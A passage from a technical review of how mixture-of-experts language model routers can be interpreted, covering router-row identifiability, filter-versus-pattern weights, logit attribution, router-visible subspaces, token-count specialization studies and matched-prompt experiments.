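*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves that softmax gating parameters are identifiable only up to such a shift, and removes the freedom by setting the last expert's parameters to zero. Centring the rows also removes it. In the previous section, centring turned the rows (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1) into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). Subtracting the last row from every row gives (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0) instead. The zero row belongs to expert 2 after centring but to expert 3 after this subtraction, so a zero row in either version does not mean that the expert ignores the state.

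A sigmoid score p, by contrast, determines its logit s through s = ln(p / (1 − p)). This simple inversion requires the scores before any rescaling to sum to one. *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating* (2024) proves that sigmoid gating parameters are identifiable with no leftover shift, provided that the expert functions are also identifiable.

A log of selected experts shows only that each selected expert outscored each unselected one, which gives k(N − k) inequalities per token, or 112 in gpt-oss-20b. Multiplying all the rows and biases by the same positive number preserves these inequalities, so the log doesn't determine the scale of the rows, just as it doesn't determine the vector common to all of them. Tokens for which a selected and an unselected expert nearly tie are the most informative, because they leave little room for the boundary between those two experts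 to move.

| What the log contains | What it determines | What stays unknown, even with varied states |
|---|---|---|
| All raw logits | Every row and bias | Nothing |
| Softmax probabilities of all experts | Differences between rows and between biases | A vector and a constant shared by all experts |
| Selected experts only | Which score was higher in each comparison | The shared vector and constant, the scale, and any change too small to reverse a recorded comparison |

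Recovering router rows from a selection log requires estimating all the rows together. A classifier trained to predict whether one expert ran may have weights that don't match that expert's row. For example, the expert in the previous section that ran on both praise and abuse had a row of zeros, but a classifier could give it quite different weights.

In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the common vector can be dropped. When they subtracted the average row in four models with 16 to 64 experts per layer, the routers selected exactly the same experts and prediction loss did not change.

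### The row is a filter and the signature is a pattern

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Neuroscientists have long trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights as a map of the brain regions involved, which mistakes a filter for a pattern. The same distinction applies to expert routing, where a router row is a filter and a residual-stream signature is a pattern.

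In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance, and another records the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second channel from the first isolates the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1), although the signal's pattern is (1, 0). Similarly, suppose that coordinate 1 of a router's input rises with French and also with informal style, and coordinate 2 rises with informal style only. A router row of (1, −1) then responds to French alone. A researcher who interpreted the row's entries one by one would conclude that the expert avoids informal text, when the negative weight only cancels the effect of style.

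Another of their examples has two groups with average states (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the signature δ is (3, 0). Within each group, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Because a logit is linear in the state, the difference in average logit between the groups is w · δ. How well the logit separates the groups also depends on its standard deviation within each group, √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Dividing the difference by this standard deviation gives Cohen's d.

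| Row | Cosine similarity with the signature | Difference in average logit | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3 | 2.97 |
| (1, 2) | 0.45 | 3 | 4.63 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The row (1, 2) separates the groups much better than the row that points exactly along the signature. The groups don't differ on the second coordinate, but its noise is negatively correlated with the noise in the first, so weighting it cancels part of that noise. Ranking experts by the cosine similarity between their rows and the signature would put these two rows in the wrong order.

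Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern belonging to a filter w is proportional to Σw, where Σ is now the covariance of all the data. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's output. For the row (1, 2), Σw is a multiple of (1, 0), the direction of the signature. A filter is guaranteed to point along its pattern only when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no reason to expect this of a language model's states.

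Σwᵢ is the direction in which states tend to move when expert i's logit rises, whatever the cause. It matches the French signature only if French accounts for most of the variation in the logit. If the logit also varies with legal vocabulary, Σwᵢ will contain some of both. Unlike the row itself, Σwᵢ depends on the text used to estimate the covariance. A signature also depends on the comparison group, so comparing French with English gives a different signature from comparing French with Spanish. As in the previous section, the centred row is safer for all these calculations.

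Ahrac and colleagues showed that a row accumulates the states of its expert's tokens. An average state is a pattern, so training may make rows look somewhat like patterns. A learned row can also subtract states, which would let it cancel disturbances as the row (1, −1) does. This ability may be part of what their centroid router lacks, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Tracing a logit back to earlier layers

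A state is itself a sum, so a researcher can ask which part of it produced a high logit. Just before a layer's router, the residual stream x consists of the token's embedding (the vector that the model first assigns to the token), the outputs of all the attention layers so far and the outputs of all the earlier MoE layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, multiply each of these terms by the router row separately. A term c contributes

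wᵢ · (γ ⊙ c) / RMS(x)

to the logit of expert i, and the contributions add up to the whole logit apart from any bias. The same method splits an attention output by attention head and source token, and an MoE output by expert.

The divisor RMS(x) complicates the interpretation because it depends on all the terms together. Suppose the row is (5, 0), the gain is 1 everywhere, the embedding is (1, 3) and the attention output is (0, 4). Then x = (1, 7), its RMS is 5, and the logit is 1. The method attributes all of this logit to the embedding and none to attention. Without the attention output, though, the RMS would fall to 2.24 and the logit would rise to 2.24. Li and colleagues accept the approximation because it keeps the relative sizes of the contributions. In a router without biases, a change in the divisor multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so their order stays the same.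 In a router with biases, such as gpt-oss-20b's, a change in the divisor can change which experts run.

They applied the method to four models. For the attention and MoE layers, they used 5,000 web texts cut to 32 tokens. A term that contributes equally to every expert's score doesn't change which experts are selected, so they measured a term's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts. In OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, the embedding strongly influenced routing only in the first two layers. From the fifth layer on, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually had more influence than those of attention.

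A few individual experts strongly influenced routing several layers later. In OLMoE, removing the output of expert 9 in layer 1 (counting from 0) changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than removing the output of any other expert in layer 1. If a later router tends to send French tokens to a particular expert, that expert's logit may therefore depend more on the output of one earlier expert than on the token's embedding.

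The method measures only each term's direct contribution. When Li and colleagues set the output of expert 9 to zero and ran the rest of the model, the strong influence of layer 4 disappeared too. They concluded that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4, and that the two must occur together to affect later routing strongly. A breakdown of a later logit would have attributed to expert 14 a contribution that existed only because expert 9 had run.

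Their results on promotion and inhibition are less secure. They treat a positive contribution as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it. They report that attention outputs in OLMoE tend to promote experts locally and inhibit them over longer distances. But a term that contributes −1 to one expert and −3 to all the others makes the first expert more likely to be selected. Raw router rows can share a large common component, which could make a term's contributions negative for every expert without affecting the selection. Subtracting the average contribution across experts would show which experts the term promotes relative to the others.

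### The part of a state that a router can use

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, divide the state h into a part the router can use and a part it cannot. They take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the router matrix, W = USVᵀ, and keep the columns of V with non-zero singular values. These columns are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the router rows. Projecting the state onto this space gives the router-visible part, VVᵀh. The remainder, the router-blind part, is perpendicular to every row, so it adds zero to every logit in that layer. The visible part has at most 32 dimensions out of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b, and at most 128 out of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

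The visible part of a state can still include a component that doesn't affect routing. For example, the rows (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1) span the whole plane, so every state counts as fully visible, although only the second coordinate can change which expert scores highest. Labzin and colleagues avoid this problem by centring the rows before the SVD. In a real model, centring normally removes only one dimension, but a state's component along it may be large, because states tend to have a strong component in common.

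Ye and colleagues analysed six models on about two million tokens of web text. They trained probes on each part of the state to predict which expert had the highest logit in the current layer or the next one.

| Part of the state | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The visible part contains, by construction, everything needed to calculate the logits, so a sufficiently trained probe has to reach almost perfect accuracy. The 99% result confirms that the researchers did the split correctly.

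The 67% is a real finding, since the router's current choice can usually be predicted from the blind part even though that part has no influence on it. This is possible because filters differ from patterns, and the pattern Σwᵢ need not lie in the space that the rows span. If French text moves both a visible coordinate and a blind one, the router uses the visible coordinate, while a probe can predict the router's choice from the blind one. "Router-blind" therefore means that the router doesn't use this copy of the information, though the visible part may well contain the same information.

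Only the part of a signature that is visible to the router can change a logit, and most of the signature's length may lie outside that part. A router row can therefore respond strongly to French and still have a cosine similarity near zero with the French signature.

The figures for the next layer are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues conclude that the visible part contains almost no information about the next choice, and that experts transform the blind part to prepare the next routing decision. But the visible part's 35% accuracy is far above random guessing among 32 to 128 experts. The blind part also has many times more dimensions, so a probe has more inputs to predict from. A comparison with random subspaces the same size as the visible part would show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from size alone.

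Size also affects the evidence that the routing signal "rotates" from layer to layer. The blind parts of adjacent layers had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.90, and the visible parts had much lower ones. If a state of 2,048 numbers did not change between two layers, and the two routers used unrelated random subspaces of 128 dimensions, the visible parts would have an average cosine similarity of about 0.06 and the blind parts about 0.94. A large contrast can therefore arise without any change in the state. The measurement does support the conclusion that adjacent routers use largely different directions.

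Labzin and colleagues found more continuity between layers when they accounted for the change of directions. Using the visible coordinates of the same tokens in every layer, they rotated each layer's coordinates to match the average of all layers as closely as possible. They then fitted a single linear map to predict each layer's coordinates from those of the layer before. On new text, the map explained 39–71% of the variance with the rotations and 3–22% without them. With the rotations, it explained 79–90% as much variance as separate maps for each pair of layers. Rotations fitted to mismatched tokens gave almost no improvement.

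In addition to the single map, each layer needs its own rotation. In OLMoE, the map has about 4,000 parameters, and the rotations add roughly 30,000. Still, the result shows that the visible part of a state contains a good deal of information about the next layer's visible part, which the low cosine similarities do not reflect.

### Large coordinates and surface features

Ye and colleagues also report that router weights are largest on the coordinates with the largest values. The correlation between a coordinate's average magnitude in the states and its average magnitude in the router rows was about 0.6, with individual layers ranging from 0.11 to 0.87. The researchers used the raw rows, so some of this correlation may come from the vector that all the rows share.

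A second test avoids that problem. Probes given only the 2% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude predicted the top expert with 31 to 78% accuracy in the layers listed, compared with 1 to 6% for a random 2%. In OLMoE, 40 coordinates were enough for about 50% accuracy. The researchers call these coordinates "causally sufficient" to drive routing, but probe accuracy doesn't show this, since their probes also predicted the current expert 67% of the time from the blind part, which has no causal effect on that choice. Testing sufficiency would require setting the other coordinates to zero and running the router itself.

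The directions along which the states vary most leave out some of what the router uses. Labzin and colleagues compared the visible space with the same number of these high-variance directions. Values along the high-variance directions better predicted the corresponding values in the next layer, explaining 79 to 86% of the variance, compared with 37 to 54% for the visible directions. But a linear decoder recovered only 40 to 80% of the selected experts from the high-variance directions, compared with about 99% or more from the visible space, as expected from how that space is constructed.

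According to Ye and colleagues, routing largely bypasses surface features. Their probes found more information about language, token identity and position in the blind part than in the visible part, especially in middle layers, though the blind part again has the advantage of being larger. Yet the routing as a whole clearly reflects token identity, since Nuriyev and Kulp could reconstruct text from it. Given only the expert selections for a single token, a simpler network of theirs identified that token 63.1% of the time from a vocabulary of 201,088. It used selections from all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, including the early and late layers where Ye and colleagues also found surface features in the visible part. The two results are compatible if the middle layers contribute little to identifying the token, but nobody has measured how well tokens can be identified from the middle layers alone.

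### From single experts to expert paths

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts respond to many unrelated things, and propose the expert path as a better unit of interpretation. They record each token's top expert at nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and group the tokens that have the same expert at all nine. They used about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 500 colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in program code.

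Tokens that share a path are likely to form a coherent group whatever the individual experts do, because two tokens that match at all nine layers probably have similar states throughout. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that N experts in each of L layers allow N^L paths, far more than a typical training set could cover, and proposes a router design that restricts the choice. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths. The colons also came from very different kinds of text, and their paths may reflect the surrounding code or prose as much as the function of the colon.

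Comparing the parts of the state is more informative. At each of the nine layers, the researchers sorted tokens into 32 clusters using the visible part, the blind part or the whole state, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, and at least 95% of each sample passed an automated interpretability check. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state. Groups from the blind part mostly repeated a single token, whereas those from the visible part contained different words with related uses.

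This supports the claim that the visible part gives less weight to a token's identity than the rest of the state does. It doesn't quite support the abstract's statement that clusters in the visible part are more monosemantic, because a cluster that contains only the word "sugar" is also about one thing. The comparison also lacks a control subspace with the same number of dimensions as the visible part, so it doesn't show whether the router's particular directions matter or whether other small subspaces would produce similar clusters.

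Even if paths are monosemantic, we can infer little about an expert from the label of a path it is on. With nine layers of 32 experts, each expert is on about 1.1 trillion possible paths. An expert on the path for exhibitions could therefore also be on paths for cholesterol, brand names and thousands of other things. In addition, the paths include only the top expert at each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four, so an expert that usually ranks second to fourth rarely appears in them.

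## Counting which tokens reach which expert

The oldest way to study experts is to run a large collection of text through the model, log which experts run on each token, and tabulate the log by a known property of the tokens, such as their spelling, part of speech, position, topic or language. This method doesn't require router rows or hidden states. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Shazeer and colleagues did a preliminary study of this kind in 2017, on a translation model with 2,048 experts in one layer.

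A raw count means little until the researcher divides it by something, and studies differ in what they divide by. Take the number of legal tokens that reach a certain expert. Dividing it by all legal tokens gives the expert's selection rate on legal text. Dividing it by all of the expert's tokens gives the legal share of the expert's work. The two can be far apart, but comparing each with its own average gives the same ratio:

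P(expert | legal) / P(expert) = P(legal | expert) / P(legal).

The ratio is 1 if the expert runs on the same share of legal tokens as of all tokens. It has a ceiling, because no expert can run on more than 100% of legal tokens. An expert that runs on a quarter of all tokens can have a ratio of at most 4, and one that runs on an eighth can have a ratio of at most 8.

### Four early studies

*ST-MoE* (2022) examined a model with two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads a text with some passages blanked out and a decoder that writes the missing passages. Each stack has six MoE layers of 32 experts. The researchers read through the token assignments by hand and found encoder experts that mostly processed punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. They say they picked these from many examples without a clear pattern.

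They measured only how widely the markers that stand for blanks spread over the experts. The entropy of that spread was 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder and 3.4 in the decoder, compared with 3.5 for a perfectly even spread. This is equivalent to using 3 to 9 experts equally in the encoder and about 30 in the decoder.

A multilingual version of the model had no experts for particular languages. One expert, for example, processed both "for" and the French "pour". The researchers trace this to load balancing, which they applied within groups of usually two to four sequences. Such a group contains only a few languages, so balancing it tends to spread each language's tokens across all the experts.

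*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a Mistral AI model that sends each token to 2 of 8 experts in every layer. Its developers counted how often each expert was selected in three layers on the Pile, a text collection with labelled sources. The distribution over experts was very similar for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. Syntactic patterns were clearer. For example, code indentation always went to the same experts.

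The developers also found that in layer 15, consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert 24 to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Neighbouring tokens are therefore not independent observations, and a million tokens from a few long documents are weaker evidence than a million from many short ones.

*OpenMoE* (2024) found that the experts in a model with 32 experts per layer specialized little by domain or programming language. They specialized more by natural language, and both simplified and traditional Chinese were routed disproportionately to experts 5 and 16. Specialization by token ID was by far the strongest. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, which the researchers called "context-independent specialization". "Have", "has" and "had" were among the top tokens of expert 30.

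This also explained an apparent specialization by domain. Much of the code and mathematics went to expert 21, and the tokens most often routed to it included "=" and the newline, which are common in both. A researcher counting only by domain might have called it the code expert.

*OLMoE* (2024), the report on a model that runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, found much stronger domain preferences. Many experts ran on far more or far less than the expected 12.5% of tokens from a particular source, and one expert in the first layer ran on nearly all arXiv tokens. On C4, a general web crawl, tokens were spread much more evenly across experts.

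The same report measured vocabulary specialisation, the share of a token ID's occurrences for which a given expert was the router's first choice. In layer 7, one expert received 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus", and others received words for family members or units of measurement. The expert that received family words was also among the three most active on books, another link between domain and vocabulary. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the input token.

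Lists of an expert's top tokens can mislead, whether they are ranked by percentage or by count. OLMoE's list of percentages includes any token ID with at least 10 occurrences, so some of its 100% figures may rest on ten observations. A token with a true rate of 75% would reach the expert all ten times about once in 18 tries, and a vocabulary contains thousands of rare tokens, so some could reach 100% by chance. Ranking by count gives larger samples but favours tokens that are common everywhere. Mohamud and colleagues used this method to list the 20 token IDs that reached each expert most often across 4.5 million positions. In OpenMoE's lists, also ranked by count, the newline is a top token for several experts.

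### Why the studies disagree

OLMoE's developers also applied their measure to Mixtral and found selection rates close to 25% in every domain and layer, so the difference between the two models is real. Both they and the OpenMoE researchers suspect that Mistral AI built Mixtral from a trained dense model, which has a single feed-forward network per layer. If every expert starts as a copy of that network, the experts may stay similar. This outside guess cannot fully explain weak domain preference, because OpenMoE's developers trained their model from scratch and still found little domain preference.

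The number of experts is another possible explanation. Each Mixtral expert runs on a quarter of tokens, so its share of a domain's tokens can be at most 4 times its overall share. For OLMoE, the limit is 8 times. *ReMoE* (2024) compared two small models with eight experts each. In the standard model, most experts processed all domains about equally. The other model's router let the number of active experts vary from token to token. In one of that model's layers, a single expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question site StackExchange. A model with only eight experts can therefore send some domains heavily to one expert, and the routing rule also affects how tokens are distributed.

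Studies also summarise their counts differently. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calculated the over-representation ratio for every expert and each of 16 Pile sources in three layers of gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had sharp peaks on GitHub or arXiv. The paper concludes that experts do not correspond to the Pile's sources. OLMoE's charts instead draw attention to the peaks. A model would fit either description if most of its experts were nearly neutral between sources and a few were used much more for some sources than for others.

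An even spread is also a weak baseline. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared a learned router with a frozen one, in models that route whole sequences, and found similar assignments on web text. Even a frozen router's choices depend on the states it reads, so uneven counts don't show that training taught the router to recognise a topic. To show that, a researcher would have to find a stronger link between topic and expert with the learned router than with the frozen one.

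### Tokens, context and parts of speech

If routing depended only on token identity, we could predict it from a table of past selections. Lasy and colleagues built such a table, recording the experts each token ID usually reached, and used it to predict selections on new text. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For an expert that runs on one token in eight, always predicting selection gives an F1 of 0.22.

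| Model and layer | F1 from the current token | F1 from the current and previous tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| OLMoE, layer 11 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, the token alone is therefore a weak predictor of which experts will run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw the same change with depth when they put "apple" into an everyday context and a programming context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word to mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They attribute OpenMoE's contrary finding to insufficient training.

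*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compared different tokens in programs generated from the same opening. Their expert sets overlapped by 0.09 in the first layer and by 0.22 in layer 14, 14 times the overlap expected by chance. Sharing a context thus makes different tokens more likely to reach the same experts in the middle layers. The paper suggests that OpenMoE missed this because it didn't analyze the layers separately, though OpenMoE's researchers say they saw no significant differences between layers.

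Part of speech lies between token identity and topic. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models. For each part of speech and layer, they calculated the share of its processing done by the k experts that handled it most. They also measured how far each expert's mix of parts of speech differed from that of the whole corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical mixes. They then trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path.

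| Model | Share of top k experts if routing were even | Actual share | Average KL divergence | Accuracy from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 25.0% | 51.9% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.0% | 50.2% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12.5% | 48.5% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 48.8% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 9.4% | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6.7% | 38.9% | 0.73 | 0.82 |

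The gap between the first two columns overstates how sensitive the experts are to grammar. If a few experts received many tokens of every part of speech, they would be the top experts for all of them, and the score would be high even if routing ignored grammar. The KL divergence doesn't have this problem. It is lowest for DBRX and Mixtral, partly because experts that run on a quarter of all tokens cannot over-represent any part of speech more than fourfold.

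Guessing the most common part of speech for each written word was right 91% of the time, better than any of the paths. A path that only identified the word would therefore be enough to explain the high accuracy figures. Words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would make a better test because their written form doesn't determine their part of speech.

### Do a few experts do most of the work?

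Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates on every topic. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each question they recorded the softmax weights of all experts, by default at the last token of the prompt, and averaged them by domain. An expert was a candidate for the committee if it ranked among its layer's top k in more than 80% of the domains. From these candidates, they kept the experts with the best trade-offs between a high rank and a stable one. Committees had one to five members. The strongest, four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, received 70.5% of the routing weight.

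Measuring routing at the last token weakens the claim about topics. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way, for instance with "Answer:", so the prompts from all nine domains may have ended in nearly the same token. The OLMoE results suggest that they did. If the load were even over the recorded tokens, each expert would run on 12.5% of them and could hardly receive more than 12.5% of the weight, but one committee member in the first layer received 21.5%. OLMoE's developers found much more even use on ordinary web text, so the committee probably doesn't reflect how the model routes tokens in general. Load balancing constrains each expert's total over all tokens, so an expert can still receive a large share of one uncommon kind.

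The researchers' check on web text in ten languages is more informative, because such texts end in many different ways. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, with 12 to 66% of the weight, but most of their members were different. In the 14 layers reported, 28 experts belonged to a web-text committee, and only 8 of them had belonged to the MMLU committee of the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. So there seems to be a common core, but it is smaller than the MMLU figures suggest.

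Membership also depends on k, the number of experts used per token. When the researchers ran OLMoE with 6 experts per token instead of 8, only 39% of the original committee remained. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they suppressed the committee in one layer at a time, and correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they did not suppress equally active experts outside the committee for comparison, so the drop may come from losing any heavily weighted experts.

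Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts per token and two shared ones. They report in *MoE Lens* that very few experts account for over half of the routing decisions in each domain, and that the expert with the highest gate weight nearly reproduces the output of all six. In some layers, the hidden state computed with only that routed expert had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 to the one computed with all six.

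That similarity is hard to interpret, because both versions include the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, two expert outputs each have length 3, and all three vectors are perpendicular to one another. The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding the residual stream to each gives states with a cosine similarity of 100/109, or about 0.92.

In their other, more direct test, running only the top expert for each token raised perplexity by about 5%. This suggests that the second to sixth experts add little on a typical token, at least while the shared experts keep running. The model may still need many experts overall, because the top expert changes from token to token.

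### How much a selection can carry

The individual counts are mostly weak evidence, but the full routing record contains a lot of information about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on gpt-oss-20b's expert selections for 100 million tokens of web text, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Some of that accuracy comes from what the decoder learned about which words tend to follow one another, since their simpler network, which was given one token's selections at a time, recovered only 63.1%.

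The record of selected experts can hold more information than is needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 of 32 experts, so one layer's selection can carry up to log₂ 35,960 = 15.1 bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. Actual selections are uneven, and Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates for the individual layers add up to 206 bits. This sum is an upper limit because the layers' selections carry some of the same information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

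Now consider a single expert that runs on a fraction p of all tokens. Learning whether it ran on a given token provides at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.125 this is 0.54 bits, less than a twenty-seventh of what the layer's full selection can carry. The successful reconstruction is therefore no evidence that any one expert identifies anything. Besides, those 0.54 bits cover everything that influences the selection, and the concept in a label may account for very little of them.

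Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 20,000 from legal text, and an expert with an average load runs on half of those.

| | Expert runs | Expert doesn't run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Other tokens | 115,000 | 865,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 125,000 | 875,000 | 1,000,000 |

The expert favours legal text fourfold, but as in the earlier French example, most of its selections (92%) are on other text. When it runs, the probability that the token is legal text rises from 2% to only 8%. On average, knowing whether it runs removes about 0.012 bits of uncertainty about whether a token is legal text, or 9% of the total.

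The mix of tokens an expert receives also depends on how the researcher assembles the corpus. With equal amounts of legal and other text, and the same selection rates, 81% of the expert's tokens would be legal. The expert would then look like a legal specialist, although the model had not changed. Selection rates within each topic don't depend on the mix of topics in the corpus, so they are safer to report than the composition of an expert's tokens.

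A researcher could test whether the expert simply receives words like "plaintiff" by comparing how often the word "the" reaches it in legal documents and in other documents. The surrounding sentences would still differ in length, formality and layout as well as subject, so any of these could explain a difference in the counts.

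## Comparing matched prompts

A researcher can narrow down what changed the routing by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. If both prompts have the same length and the researcher compares the routing at a word they share, neither length nor that word can explain a difference.

In most language models, attention covers only earlier tokens, so two prompts with the same opening have the same routing, apart from rounding, up to the first token that differs. After that token, almost any edit will move some experts into or out of the top k, so a change in routing means little by itself. It is more useful to compare an edit that changes the property of interest with a similar edit that doesn't, and check whether the first changes the routing more.

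### One word in two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, made this comparison for word meaning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models. Their sentence pairs came from WiC, a benchmark in which both sentences in a pair contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. "Carry", for example, has different senses in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water. Each prompt asked for a definition of the word in its context and then supplied the start of the answer, ending on the word itself, so both prompts in a pair had the same ending.

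The researchers counted the experts that the two prompts shared at each layer. Two random selections of k experts out of N share k²/N on average, so they corrected the number of shared experts, o, for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The score is 0 when the overlap between two selections is at chance level and 1 when the selections are identical. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two selections with four experts in common score 0.48. Mixtral runs 2 of 8, so two selections with one expert in common score 0.33.

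Averaged over layers, scores on about 1,000 pairs were higher in all six models when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001). The gap was small, at most about 0.06, which is slightly less than half an expert out of eight in DeepSeek-R1 and less than a tenth of an expert out of two in Mixtral. It was widest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment by Olson and colleagues shows that meaning affects routing, but not that it matters more than the word. Pairs with different senses still had overlap scores of roughly 0.4 or more, and about 0.7 or more in Mixtral, presumably because the word and the end of the prompt were the same. These scores don't support the paper's claim that its findings challenge the assumption that routing depends mainly on the token.

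Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to be about the same subject, which could by itself increase the overlap in experts. A further experiment removed this problem by keeping the sentence and changing only the word. It used SWORDS, a collection of sentences with possible substitutes for one word in each. For example, replacing "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "notable" does not. In all six models, versions of a sentence shared more experts when the words were equivalent in meaning than when they were not (p < 0.0001).

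The SWORDS pairs keep the topic constant, but a poor substitute can make the sentence odd, as in the researchers' example where "Will you forgive me today" becomes "Will you efface me today". Wang and colleagues found that routers were less confident on shuffled or reversed text than on ordinary text, so some of the lost overlap may come from oddness rather than meaning. Together, the two experiments are still good evidence that routing depends on meaning, because oddness cannot explain the WiC result and the SWORDS result does not involve a change of topic.

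These comparisons are weaker evidence about how the model routes tokens when it reads ordinary text. Each prompt stops just before the model has to write a definition, and different senses of a word need different definitions. The OLMoE paper reports that routing in later layers depended more on the next token than on the current one, so part of the difference in routing may reflect the definition the model is about to write.

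### The same passage in different languages

Translations reverse the design, since they keep the meaning and change nearly every word. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses FLORES-200, a set of passages translated into many languages, to compare routing in English with routing in 12 other languages. It covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. Words in a translation don't line up one to one, so the paper averages the router's softmax probabilities over all the tokens in a passage, which gives one distribution over the experts for each passage, language and layer.

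They measured how far two such distributions diverge with

D = (H(m) − H̄) / (ln N − H̄),

where m is the average of the two distributions, H is entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads) and H̄ is the average of the two entropies. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The denominator corrects for the fact that routing becomes more concentrated in deeper layers, which leaves more room for divergence.

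In Qwen3, the divergence from English was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end, for every language. The other models mostly followed this pattern. Phi-3.5-MoE, however, used the same few experts for all languages in its first layer, and OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed the pattern clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

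The correction for entropy is imperfect. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, and English and French never use the same one. D is 1 if each language spreads evenly over 64 experts, but 1/7 if each uses only one. D therefore tends to understate the separation in deeper layers, where routing is concentrated. This bias could exaggerate the fall at the start, but it cannot produce the rise at the end.

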